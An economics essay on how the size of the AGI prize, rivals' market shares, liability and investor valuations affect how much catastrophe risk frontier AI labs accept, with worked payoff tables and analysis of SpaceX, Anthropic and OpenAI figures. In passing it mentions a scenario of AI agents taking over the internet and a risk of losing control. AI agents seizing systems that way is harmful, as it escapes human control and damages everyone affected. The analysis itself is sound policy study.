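# How the Expected Value of AGI Affects the Risks AI Labs Accept

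## What the AGI prize is and how its size can change a lab's choices

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that sold such systems would be selling a substitute for a large part of the world's paid labour, so some companies and investors estimate the value of AGI from current wages.

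Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that their leaders met the president in September 2026, along with the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the industry runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic have little besides AI, whereas Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to fall back on.

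The people who run these labs expect AGI to arrive soon and bring large benefits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2026 essay that powerful AI could be two years away and would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything" (quoted in Semafor). In the same essay, according to Quartz, he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that he expected faster science and higher productivity to improve the quality of life enormously. 龙 reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, for a Chinese financial site, that by July 2026 Altman thought AGI was very close and that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training the models.

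Those expectations concern AI as a whole. Opinions vary more on how much a single lab would gain by reaching AGI first. In October 2026, Altman described to his staff three ways AI development might end. In one of them, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning it disables its rivals' chips. A lab that believes in that ending has far more at stake in being first than a lab that expects several companies to share the market.

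### Why speed and safety compete

A lab runs on compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three need the same chips, so more computing for one leaves less for the others. Staff and management attention are scarce too. Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI had dropped products he considered good, including the video generator Sora and the Atlas browser, to concentrate its compute and talent elsewhere (虎嗅网, *Sam Altman最新访谈*, 2026, in Chinese). Safety research could lose resources in the same way.

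The third scarce resource is time. Researchers often have to study a model to learn how it misbehaves, and a lab in a hurry moves on to the next model sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research.

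The conflict is only partial. Labs learn something about safety by working with their models, and in Gan's model half of ordinary safety learning needs no compute of its own. A reputation for care can also help a lab compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Where that works, safety improves a lab's chance of winning, but it doesn't give the lab more chips or time.

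### The payoff and a worked example

Gan writes down what a lab is trying to maximise. Without a term that discounts later arrival, the payoff is:

**chance of avoiding catastrophe × (chance of winning × prize + stand-alone value)**

The *prize* is the extra value the lab expects from winning the race to AGI. The *stand-alone value* is what it keeps whether or not it wins, provided no catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe wipes out both, so the first factor multiplies everything in the brackets. If losing the race would ruin a lab's existing business, that business counts as part of the prize, since the lab keeps it only by winning.

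A larger prize gives a lab more reason to hurry, because the lab gains more by being first. It also gives the lab more reason to be careful, because the lab would lose the prize if a catastrophe killed its people. Which effect is stronger depends on the numbers.

Suppose that speeding up raises a lab's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent but makes a catastrophe more likely. Let the prize be 100 and the stand-alone value 200, in billions of dollars. If no catastrophe happens, the lab expects 250 at the slower speed (half of 100, plus 200) and 260 at the faster speed. Speeding up is worth it as long as the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by no more than 10/260 of its former level, or 3.8 percent. This is the lab's *risk tolerance*, the largest proportional cut in the chance of avoiding catastrophe that it accepts for a given gain in its chance of winning.

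If the prize is 1,000 and nothing else changes, the lab expects 700 at the slower speed and 800 at the faster one, so it accepts a relative cut of up to 100/800, or 12.5 percent, in its chance of avoiding catastrophe. If that chance started at 95 percent, the lab with the smaller prize would let it fall to about 91 percent, and the lab with the larger prize to about 83 percent.

| Prize | Stand-alone value | Expected at 50% | Expected at 60% | Risk tolerance |
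|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 250 | 260 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 700 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 5,200 | 6,200 | 16.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 70 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 600 | 16.7% |

When the prize rises from 100 to 1,000, the gain from speeding up grows tenfold, from 10 to 100. The value a catastrophe would destroy grows only about threefold, from 260 to 800, because the stand-alone value stays at 200. The lab therefore tolerates more risk. As the prize grows very large, the stand-alone value becomes negligible, the gain and the potential loss grow almost in proportion, and the lab's tolerance approaches a limit of 16.7 percent (10 divided by 60). If the stand-alone value is zero, the tolerance is 16.7 percent whatever the size of the prize.

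In general,

$$\text{risk tolerance} = \frac{\text{gain in chance of winning}}{\text{new chance of winning} + \dfrac{\text{stand-alone value}}{\text{prize}}}$$

The prize appears here only in a ratio with the stand-alone value. A lab with a prize of 100 and a stand-alone value of 20 has the same risk tolerance as one with 1,000 and 200. Doubling AGI's value to both the winner and the losers would therefore leave that tolerance unchanged. So an estimate of the whole market is little help in predicting risk-taking until one knows how the market divides. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic boasts of a $30 trillion total addressable market, which is the most revenue a company could earn in a year if it captured every customer. That money is part of the prize if it would all go to the first lab, but if most of it would be open to several good labs, it belongs largely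 to the stand-alone value and makes each of them more careful.

By the same reasoning, the belief that second place is worthless is very dangerous because it sets the stand-alone value to zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and the bottom rows of the table also give a double-digit figure.

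### How far winning depends on speed

A lab's risk tolerance also depends on how much going faster raises its chance of winning. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If two labs are otherwise level, a lead of about five and a half months would raise one lab's chance from 50 to 60 percent, as in the example. If a lead counted for half as much, the same five and a half months would raise its chance only to 55 percent, and with a prize of 1,000 and a stand-alone value of 200, its risk tolerance would fall from 12.5 to 6.7 percent. Gan chose the 2.5, rather than measuring it, so that three racing labs in the model would put half their compute into capability research, and nobody knows how much a year's lead really improves a lab's odds.

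Contests for the prize range from winner-take-all, in which the first lab to reach AGI gets the whole prize, to those in which timing doesn't affect who gets it. In the latter case, even a vast prize gives labs no reason to hurry. Coming later can also have advantages. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

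A lab's position in the race also affects how large a cut it accepts. With a prize of 1,000 and a stand-alone value of 200, a laggard that can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent accepts a cut of 25 percent. A leader that can raise its chance from 80 to 90 percent accepts a cut of 9.1 percent. Both gain ten percentage points, but the leader accepts a smaller cut because it already has much more to lose.

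### When several labs share the danger

Economists who model these races usually describe the danger as a *hazard*, the rate at which an event, such as a catastrophe or a breakthrough, occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. The risk accumulates over time, so in Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent over a year.

A *shared catastrophe* is a disaster caused by one lab that destroys the stakes of all of them. In the simple payoff, having reckless rivals makes a lab neither more nor less careful. If the rivals have a 50% chance of destroying everything, the lab's expected payoff is halved at either speed, so whichever speed was better before is still better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that in a winner-take-all race, the shared loss cancels out of the players' decision, and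 they race however large that loss is.

The labs' joint behavior depends on the *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no lab gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two evenly matched labs each have a stand-alone value of 200, and each one that speeds up cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 10 percent. For simplicity, let that chance be 100 percent if both go slowly. With a prize of 100, a 10 percent cut is more than either lab will accept, so the equilibrium is for both to go slowly. With a prize of 1,000, each does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so both speed up. Each then has the same 50 percent chance of winning as if both had gone slowly, but its payoff is 567 instead of 700. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* calls this a collective-action problem. The research it describes, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno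 de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), finds that in a crowded enough market firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

The payoff leaves out money costs. Suppose that speeding up costs 5, the lab has no stand-alone value, and there was no risk of catastrophe before. A lab with a prize of 100 now accepts a catastrophe risk of up to 8.3 percent, and one with a prize of 1,000 accepts up to 15.8 percent. Without the cost, both accepted up to 16.7 percent. The absolute size of the prize therefore affects how much risk a lab accepts when speeding up costs money, because the same cost is a smaller share of a larger prize. Costs can also reduce the number of competitors. Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, studies a winner-take-all contest in which every team must pay for its research,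 win or lose, and concludes that only the most competitive teams will take part.

It also assumes that the worst a lab can do is lose everything it has. Limited liability makes that roughly true for shareholders, who normally cannot lose more than they put in. If a catastrophe also cost the lab 1,000 in damages, the tolerance of 12.5 percent in the example would drop to 5.6, as if the stand-alone value had risen by 1,000. Debt raises the tolerance. If the lab with a prize of 100 and a stand-alone value of 200 owed 150 to lenders, its shareholders would accept a cut of 9.1 percent, up from 3.8, because the lenders would bear part of the loss in a catastrophe. No court could award damages after the end of civilisation, so liability can deter only smaller disasters. Amodei describes one that might be small enough, in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions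 of dollars of damage.

The diminishing value of wealth also lowers the risk a founder will accept, because a second billion improves the founder's life less than the first did. If four times the wealth is only twice as good, the tolerance of 12.5 percent falls to 7.8 percent. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that when racing makes the participants richer, they eventually stop once they are rich enough, though often not at the point that would be best for everyone. Diminishing value probably restrains founders more than it restrains a pension fund with a small stake in each lab.

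Motives other than money are the hardest part of the prize to estimate, because they can make it larger or smaller. OpenAI's Charter says that the company would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. A lab that fully meant this would have a prize of nearly zero and would accept hardly any extra risk to be first. But a lab that thinks its rivals are careless, or fears that an authoritarian state will build AGI first, has a reason to win besides money, so its prize is larger than its financial stake. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds both kinds of view. He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but also that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that being ahead gives a lab more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole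 field. Karpf is willing to assume that the concern is genuine, but he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

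## SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market estimate and the practice of valuing AGI by wages

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over his AI lab xAI in February 2026. In May it filed to sell shares to the public, and in its prospectus it estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion was AI. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) pointed out that the gross domestic product of the United States is only slightly larger. Whether a figure like this gives a lab a reason to hurry depends on what it measures and on how much of the money would go to whoever reached AGI first.

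### What SpaceX counted

SpaceX explains its methods in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June. The breakdown matches the one Fortune (2026) reported from the original filing of 20 May. Reuters had already reported the total in April in *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026). All the figures exclude China and Russia.

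| Market | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise applications of AI | $22.7 trillion | An outside estimate of the whole digital economy in 2026 |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | Chips needed in 2030, at 2025 rental prices |
| Connectivity | $1.6 trillion | Mainly households and mobile devices, at average prices |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 billion | About 5.5 billion people paying $12 a month on average |
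| Digital advertising | $600 billion | World spending in 2025 |
| Space | $370 billion | World market in 2025 |

SpaceX calculates most of the smaller AI figures from quantities and prices. For infrastructure, it starts with an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the world's data centres will need 235 gigawatts in 2030. It assigns 70 percent of that to AI, calculates that this would power about 104 million chips, and assumes that each chip rents for $3.33 an hour for 80 percent of the year. The total is $2.4 trillion. Rental prices may fall a long way by 2030, but readers can redo the calculation with a lower price.

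SpaceX shows no such calculation for the enterprise figure, which makes up 80 percent of the total. It takes the figure from an estimate of the size of the digital economy by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The organization counts economic activity "reliant on, significantly enhanced, or enabled by digital technologies", which include cloud services, internet connections, cybersecurity, blockchain and robots as well as AI. IT News Africa's *Digital Economy Expected to Grow 9.5% within the Global Economy* (2025) gives the organization's worldwide figure as $28 trillion, based on the outlook of people it surveyed. SpaceX's figure of $22.7 trillion is probably lower because it leaves out China and Russia.

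This is a strange measure of what an AI company could sell. A courier firm that runs on an app might well count as part of the digital economy, vans and drivers included, and SpaceX could earn the full $22.7 trillion only if all such firms handed over everything they produced. The estimate probably also double counts internet connections, which fall within the organization's definition and which SpaceX counts separately under connectivity. SpaceX removed satellite communications from its space figure to avoid this problem, but it describes no similar correction to the enterprise figure.

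SpaceX warns investors not to rely too heavily on its market size estimates. Its AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, about one eight-thousandth of the market it claims.

### Whether the enterprise figure stands for wages

In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Alvin Wang Graylin (2026), a technology executive who now researches the economics of AI at Stanford, interprets the $22.7 trillion enterprise figure as a forecast about wages. He puts the world market for software and information technology at only $5 to $6 trillion. He infers that the rest must come from replacing white-collar workers, whose pay he puts at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. He writes that many lab leaders and investors privately expect the first lab to reach AGI to capture a windfall of about that size.

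The claim that SpaceX calculated the number from wages is an inference, and the company's disclosed method counts against it. SpaceX took the number from an estimate of the digital economy and describes no calculation from wages.

SpaceX's descriptions of its products give the inference more support. In the June filing, the company writes that the true value of AGI lies in making "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence". It is developing a system with Tesla, called Macrohard, to run entire business processes with AI agents. In a confidential draft of 30 March, SpaceX wrote that Macrohard would let companies "onboard digital workers on demand", but it had cut that line from the paragraph by June. Elsewhere in the June filing, it presents AI as an amplifier of human ingenuity, "not as a substitute for human minds", and expects office workers to become managers of AI agents.

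Graylin is probably wrong about where the number came from, but his economic point is good. Nobody can earn $22.7 trillion a year in a software market of $5 or $6 trillion. To come near that figure, an AI company would have to sell work that employers now pay people to do.

### From one year's wages to a present value

Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces in which AI models can learn to do whole jobs, openly uses wages to value its market. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company in *Mechanize, Inc*, which calls its potential market "absurdly large" because workers earn around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. They expect most of the value of AI to come from automating ordinary work rather than from artificial geniuses. Their $60 trillion includes manual work, which AI could take over only with robots. Graylin's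 $30 trillion is a closer match for an AI system that does only cognitive work, and using it would halve every result below.

A year's wages understate what a buyer would pay for the ability to replace them, because the savings recur every year. *Capitalized labor income* is the present value of a stream of wages. If wages grow at a steady rate for ever, it is

$$\text{capitalized labor income} = \frac{\text{wages in the first year}}{\text{discount rate} - \text{growth rate}}$$

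The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and bearing risk. If the discount rate is 8 percent and wages grow 3 percent a year, the world's future wages are worth $60 trillion divided by the 5 percent difference, or $1,200 trillion. That is more than 40 times SpaceX's figure, mostly because it includes all future years, while SpaceX counts only one year of revenue.

No lab could expect to receive $1,200 trillion. AI may take over only some of the work, and the lab will keep only part of the value it creates, its *capture share*. It may also fail, and even if it succeeds it will have to wait. With illustrative numbers for each of these, the sum shrinks quickly:

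| Step | Assumption | Left over ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| World wages in one year | | 60 |
| Add up all future years | Divide by 5% | 1,200 |
| Keep only the work that AI takes over | 30% | 360 |
| Keep only the lab's capture share | 10% | 36 |
| Allow for failure | 20% chance of success | 7.2 |
| Allow for a five-year wait | 8% a year | 4.9 |

The result, $4.9 trillion, is about 0.4 percent of the starting value. (The last step supposes that the wage bill is still $60 trillion when the income begins. If it grew by 3 percent a year in the meantime, the result would be $5.7 trillion.)

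Since the steps multiply, doubling the capture share has the same effect as doubling the share of work that AI takes over or the chance of success. But some of these assumptions are more uncertain than others. The next table varies one assumption at a time, over ranges that seem defensible.

| Assumption | Range | Result ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Capture share | 1% to 50% | 0.5 to 24.5 |
| Share of work AI takes over | 10% to 100% | 1.6 to 16.3 |
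| Chance of success | 5% to 50% | 1.2 to 12.3 |
| Discount rate less growth | 10% to 2% | 2.5 to 12.3 |
| Wait | 15 years to 2 years | 2.3 to 6.2 |

The capture share changes the result most, by a factor of 50. A careless choice of the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate can distort the result as much. A gap of 1 percentage point also gives $24.5 trillion, and the value approaches infinity as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. Anyone who believes that AI will cause explosive economic growth can therefore get almost any answer from this formula.

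In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a much larger estimate of the value of human-level AI, about $13,500 trillion. He based it on a roughly tenfold rise in world output rather than on wages. The extra output comes to about $674 trillion a year, and dividing that by a 5 percent discount rate gives a present value of $13,480 trillion. This assumes the whole increase begins at once and continues forever without growing.

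Russell's increase might take a long time to arrive. Graylin cites an April 2026 survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups to forecast the American economy. The typical AI expert expected the economy to grow 5.3 percent a year up to 2050 if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. At that rate, an economy takes about 45 years to grow tenfold. If Russell's increase arrived all at once after 45 years, it would be worth about $1,500 trillion today, though this leaves out any gains before then. Musk, by contrast, has predicted that American output will rise tenfold within a decade, which would take growth of about 26 percent a year.

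Russell's figure is also an estimate of what everyone would gain, and a lab would still have to get people to pay for it. Graylin illustrates the difference with bread. If AI let bakeries make ten times as many loaves, competition might push the price of a loaf from $4 towards 40 cents. People would have ten times as much bread, but the bakeries' revenue would be about the same. The example shows why an investor can't treat the benefit to humanity as revenue, though it doesn't show that Russell overstated that benefit.

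### What happens to wages once AI can do the work

The same thing could happen to the price of labour. Employers pay today's wages because they have no cheaper way to get the work done. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year and an AI system becomes able to do the job with $6,000 of computing. Employers would then have little reason to pay a person more than the system costs, and that cost would keep falling as chips improve.

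Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued in writing for the research group Epoch AI that AGI could drive wages below subsistence level, the minimum a person needs to live. He writes that two centuries of rising wages during automation have led most economists to expect new technology to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys. But earlier machines left people plenty of other tasks to move to. AGI, as Barnett defines it, can stand in for workers in every task, so the historical pattern may not hold.

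The old wage of $60,000 is therefore the most an employer would pay a lab for the same work, and the $6,000 of computing is roughly the least a lab could charge. The price between those limits depends on competition. A lab with no rivals might charge $50,000 and keep $44,000 after paying for the computing, or 73 percent of the old wage. If several labs sold equally good systems, each might have to charge about $6,600 and would keep $600, or 1 percent. The employer would then save $53,400, which would eventually go to its customers if the employer has competitors too. This is why the table's range for the capture share is so wide.

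Cheaper work also means that people will buy more of it. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, but they call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate because the AI workforce could grow to trillions of digital workers and robots. Their forecast therefore implies that most of the $60 trillion they named as Mechanize's market will disappear and be replaced by something larger.

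So labs could earn more or less than an estimate based on the present wage bill. If the price of work falls by 90 percent, customers have to buy ten times as much for revenue to stay the same. If they buy twenty times as much, revenue doubles. If they buy no more than before, and the value of the replaced work shrinks by 10 percent a year instead of growing by 3 percent, as in the calculation above, the $4.9 trillion falls to $1.4 trillion.

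### How much of the gain a lab could keep

Graylin thinks labs will end up near the low end of the range. His example is Cisco, which made much of the equipment the internet ran on. In March 2000 it became the most valuable company in the world, at about $555 billion. Investors were right that the internet would grow, and Cisco's revenue grew with it, but they had paid too much for the shares, which then lost more than 85 percent of their value and did not return to their peak until December 2025.

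Graylin's evidence about AI itself concerns prices. In mid-2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's model was *open*, meaning anyone could download and run it. According to Graylin, the price of a given quality of output was falling more than tenfold each year, and programmers' favourite model changed almost monthly in 2025. He expects most customers to settle for cheap models that are good enough.

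He also cites a study of 51 companies' successful AI projects, which he wrote with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson. Productivity typically rose by 71 percent where AI agents worked on their own and passed only difficult cases to people, and by 30 percent where people had to approve the agents' work. The study attributes the differences in results to the organization rather than the model. Graylin concludes that the companies using AI keep the gain for now. But the study measured productivity, which can rise by the same amount whether a company's AI supplier charges a lot or a little, so it doesn't show who keeps the gain. It is better evidence that customers have to do much of the work themselves, which would give them a claim on the proceeds.

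The most obvious reply is that labs are earning a lot. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $44 billion in May 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. Graylin answers that companies were rushing to try AI agents and had no close substitute, and that neither condition will last. He adds that some of the money returns to its source, because cloud companies invest in labs that then pay them for computing.

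His answer doesn't fully address the objection. Anthropic's customers paid more than 25 times DeepSeek's price when they could have switched, so they must have thought the better model, or something else about the service, was worth it. A small gap in test scores can matter a lot to a company whose agents work for hours without supervision. But Graylin notes that the labs' own forecasts put real profits three or four years away. Growth on that scale shows that people want the product, but it is much weaker evidence of what a lab will keep once it has paid for its chips and its rivals have caught up.

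Others expect new demand to make up for falling prices. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that cheaper energy from coal led people to use more coal in total. Graylin accepts that demand will grow but thinks it must level off, as energy use per person has in rich countries, because people have only so much attention. The comparison is weaker for AI agents, which can use tokens while nobody is watching. SpaceX expects agents to keep raising how much computing each user needs. But if prices fall tenfold every year, use has to grow tenfold every year just to keep revenue level, and that seems unlikely to last long.

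Even if labs keep a large share of the gains, as the optimists expect, the prize for winning the race could still be small, because a lab might keep most of its share if it lost. In the calculation above, a lab that succeeds with a capture share of 10 percent has $24.5 trillion in present value. If it would have kept 8 percent even after a rival beat it to AGI, its stand-alone value is $19.6 trillion and its prize is $4.9 trillion. To raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, it would accept at most a 2.2 percent cut in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 16.7 percent for a lab to which second place is worth nothing.

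Graylin concludes that the race isn't worth running because the winner won't get a lasting monopoly. If labs agreed, they would have much less financial reason to take risks. But labs act on what they expect, so a lab that wrongly expects to take the whole market will accept as much risk as one that expects this correctly.

A company could also keep its share by controlling scarce computing power. Even if everyone has a good model, only companies with enough chips and electricity can run millions of copies of it. SpaceX argues that physical infrastructure, not models, will set AI companies apart. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's whole AI business took in during 2025. The price is about $5.30 per chip per hour, well above the $3.33 in SpaceX's market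 estimate, although it includes storage and networking, and some of the chips are probably newer.

The high price may not last. After the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also hopes to help build a plant that would make a terawatt of computing hardware a year, more than four times the power that RAND expects all the world's data centres to need in 2030. If SpaceX and its competitors build on anything like that scale, chips will stop being scarce and their owners will have to charge less.

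The owner of the chips also gets paid whichever lab reaches AGI, so much of this income belongs to SpaceX's stand-alone value. It would count towards the prize to the extent that having more chips also decides who wins, and SpaceX thinks companies that can supply their own computing are best placed to win the race. Yet it is renting 325,000 chips to one of xAI's main rivals. A company that expected the first lab to take everything would have had a strong reason to refuse that deal, but the deal is only weak evidence of what SpaceX believes, because SpaceX says it has enough chips left for its own models and can take the capacity back if it needs to.

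## What the 2026 financings of Anthropic and OpenAI say about investors' expectations

The prices investors paid for shares in Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are better evidence of what people expect from AGI than a company's claim of a $28.5 trillion market, because investors lose money if they are wrong, while a company can make such a claim at almost no expense. But many beliefs can lead to the same price. An investor who expects one lab to capture the whole market may pay as much for a share as one who expects several labs to do well.

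### The rounds in order

Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February, according to Quartz (2026). In March, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on 28 May, when it announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, also including the new money (Anthropic, 2026). The $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier. Anthropic's run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May.

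Both labs filed confidential draft prospectuses in June, but OpenAI then went back to private investors. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September, then lowered this to $1.25 trillion in October, not counting the new money, after some investors objected to the price. It hoped to raise up to $30 billion. The first $11 billion arrived on 6 November, and by then OpenAI expected to add at most $9 billion more (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At the start of December it was still looking for the rest. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had given investors more time and that one financial adviser couldn't find a single wealthy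 client who was interested.

Anthropic's listing went better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports an earlier expectation that the company would be worth $2 trillion, though one shareholder had suggested closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic initially offered its shares at $70 to $78, then priced them at $83 on 18 November. Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, the second-highest valuation for a company listing for the first time, after SpaceX's $1.77 trillion in June.

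When its share sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of $93.5 billion from the listing and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Of the $119.5 billion total before fees, about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Some commentators give a total of $107 billion, apparently because they leave out 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

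The shares slipped to about $82 and then passed $110 on 1 December. At that price Anthropic was worth roughly $2 trillion after all.

### What the prices require

Investors often compare companies by their *revenue multiple*, the valuation divided by a year's revenue. For annual revenue, the table uses Anthropic's own run rate for May and four times third-quarter revenue for the other rows.

| Lab and date | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Multiple |
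|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, at listing | $1,500 billion | $68 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic, 1 December | $2,000 billion | $68 billion | 29 |
| OpenAI, October | $1,250 billion | $40 billion | 31 |

Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November, but it hardly changed as a multiple of revenue, because revenue grew almost as fast. OpenAI was seeking a much higher multiple. It prefers to cite its annualized revenue at the end of September, which was $50 billion and lowers its multiple to 25, but any growing company's multiple is lower when calculated from its latest month than from a longer period. At Anthropic's listing multiple, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would support a valuation of about $880 billion. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment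 improved.

A multiple of 22 makes sense only if the company grows a great deal. To see how much, suppose that investors want a return of 10 percent a year and that in five years the lab will be worth 25 times its yearly profit. Then

$$\text{revenue needed} = \frac{\text{price today} \times 1.10^5}{25 \times \text{profit margin}}$$

where the profit margin is the part of revenue left after all costs. The next table applies this to Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

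| Profit margin in five years | Anthropic's revenue | Growth per year | OpenAI's revenue | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $644 billion | 57% | $537 billion | 68% |
| 25% | $387 billion | 42% | $322 billion | 52% |
| 40% | $242 billion | 29% | $201 billion | 38% |

These are low estimates, because both labs will probably issue more shares to pay for staff and computing, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller fraction of later profit.

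Recent results make the required growth more plausible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in three months, more than the middle row requires in a year. OpenAI grew by about half in the same quarter. It has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027, and if it reaches that, it would need to grow 32 percent a year for the following four years. But its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown in two months, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal projections.

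Both companies are operating at a loss. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million in the third quarter. Excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges, it reports a margin of 15 percent, down from 19 percent the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, but the cuts are a sign of the competition that Graylin expects to reduce the labs' share of the gains. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent roughly $2.35 for every dollar it took in.

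### Comparing the prices with the world's wages

Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $2.75 trillion in November, counting OpenAI at its asking price. That is 0.23 percent of the value of the world's future wages, which was $1,200 trillion in the earlier calculation.

The 0.23 percent depends on how much of AGI's value the two labs would keep as well as on the chance of AGI, so it should not be read as the chance of AGI alone. Under the earlier assumptions about how much work AI takes over and how long that takes, a 22.5 percent chance of AGI gives this figure if AI developers keep 10 percent of the value and half of that goes to these two labs. A 90 percent chance gives the same figure if developers keep only 2.5 percent and the two labs still get half. An investor who doubts that AGI is coming can therefore accept the same price as one who is nearly sure of it, if the doubter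 expects weaker competition that lets developers keep more of the value.

The ratio rules out some combinations of beliefs about the chance of AGI and the share of its value the labs will keep. Under the same assumptions about work and waiting, an investor who thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance and the shares are fairly priced must expect the two labs together to keep only about 2.2 percent of the value of the replaced work. An investor who gives AGI the same chance but expects the labs to keep 20 percent should think the shares are worth about nine times their price. Such investors may exist, but they can't push the price up to their estimate unless they have enough money. All the listed companies in the world are worth only a small fraction of $1,200 trillion.

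The prices may not depend on AGI. At a 25 percent margin, the two labs would need combined revenue of $709 billion in five years. That is 1.2 percent of a year's world wages, and about an eighth of Graylin's estimate of what businesses and others already spend on software and information technology. Very good programming and office tools might bring in that much. Alternatively, the prices might include a small chance of a much higher value. If Anthropic had a 95 percent chance of being worth $1 trillion and a 5 percent chance of being worth $11 trillion, its expected value would also be $1.5 trillion.

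The prices also can't show much about investors' fears of a catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone gains nothing by selling Anthropic and buying a supermarket chain, since the supermarket's shares would be worthless in the same disaster. Fear of a smaller accident that ruined only the lab responsible would lower that lab's price. Share prices can therefore discourage a lab from risking its own money, but they give it little reason to avoid a shared catastrophe.

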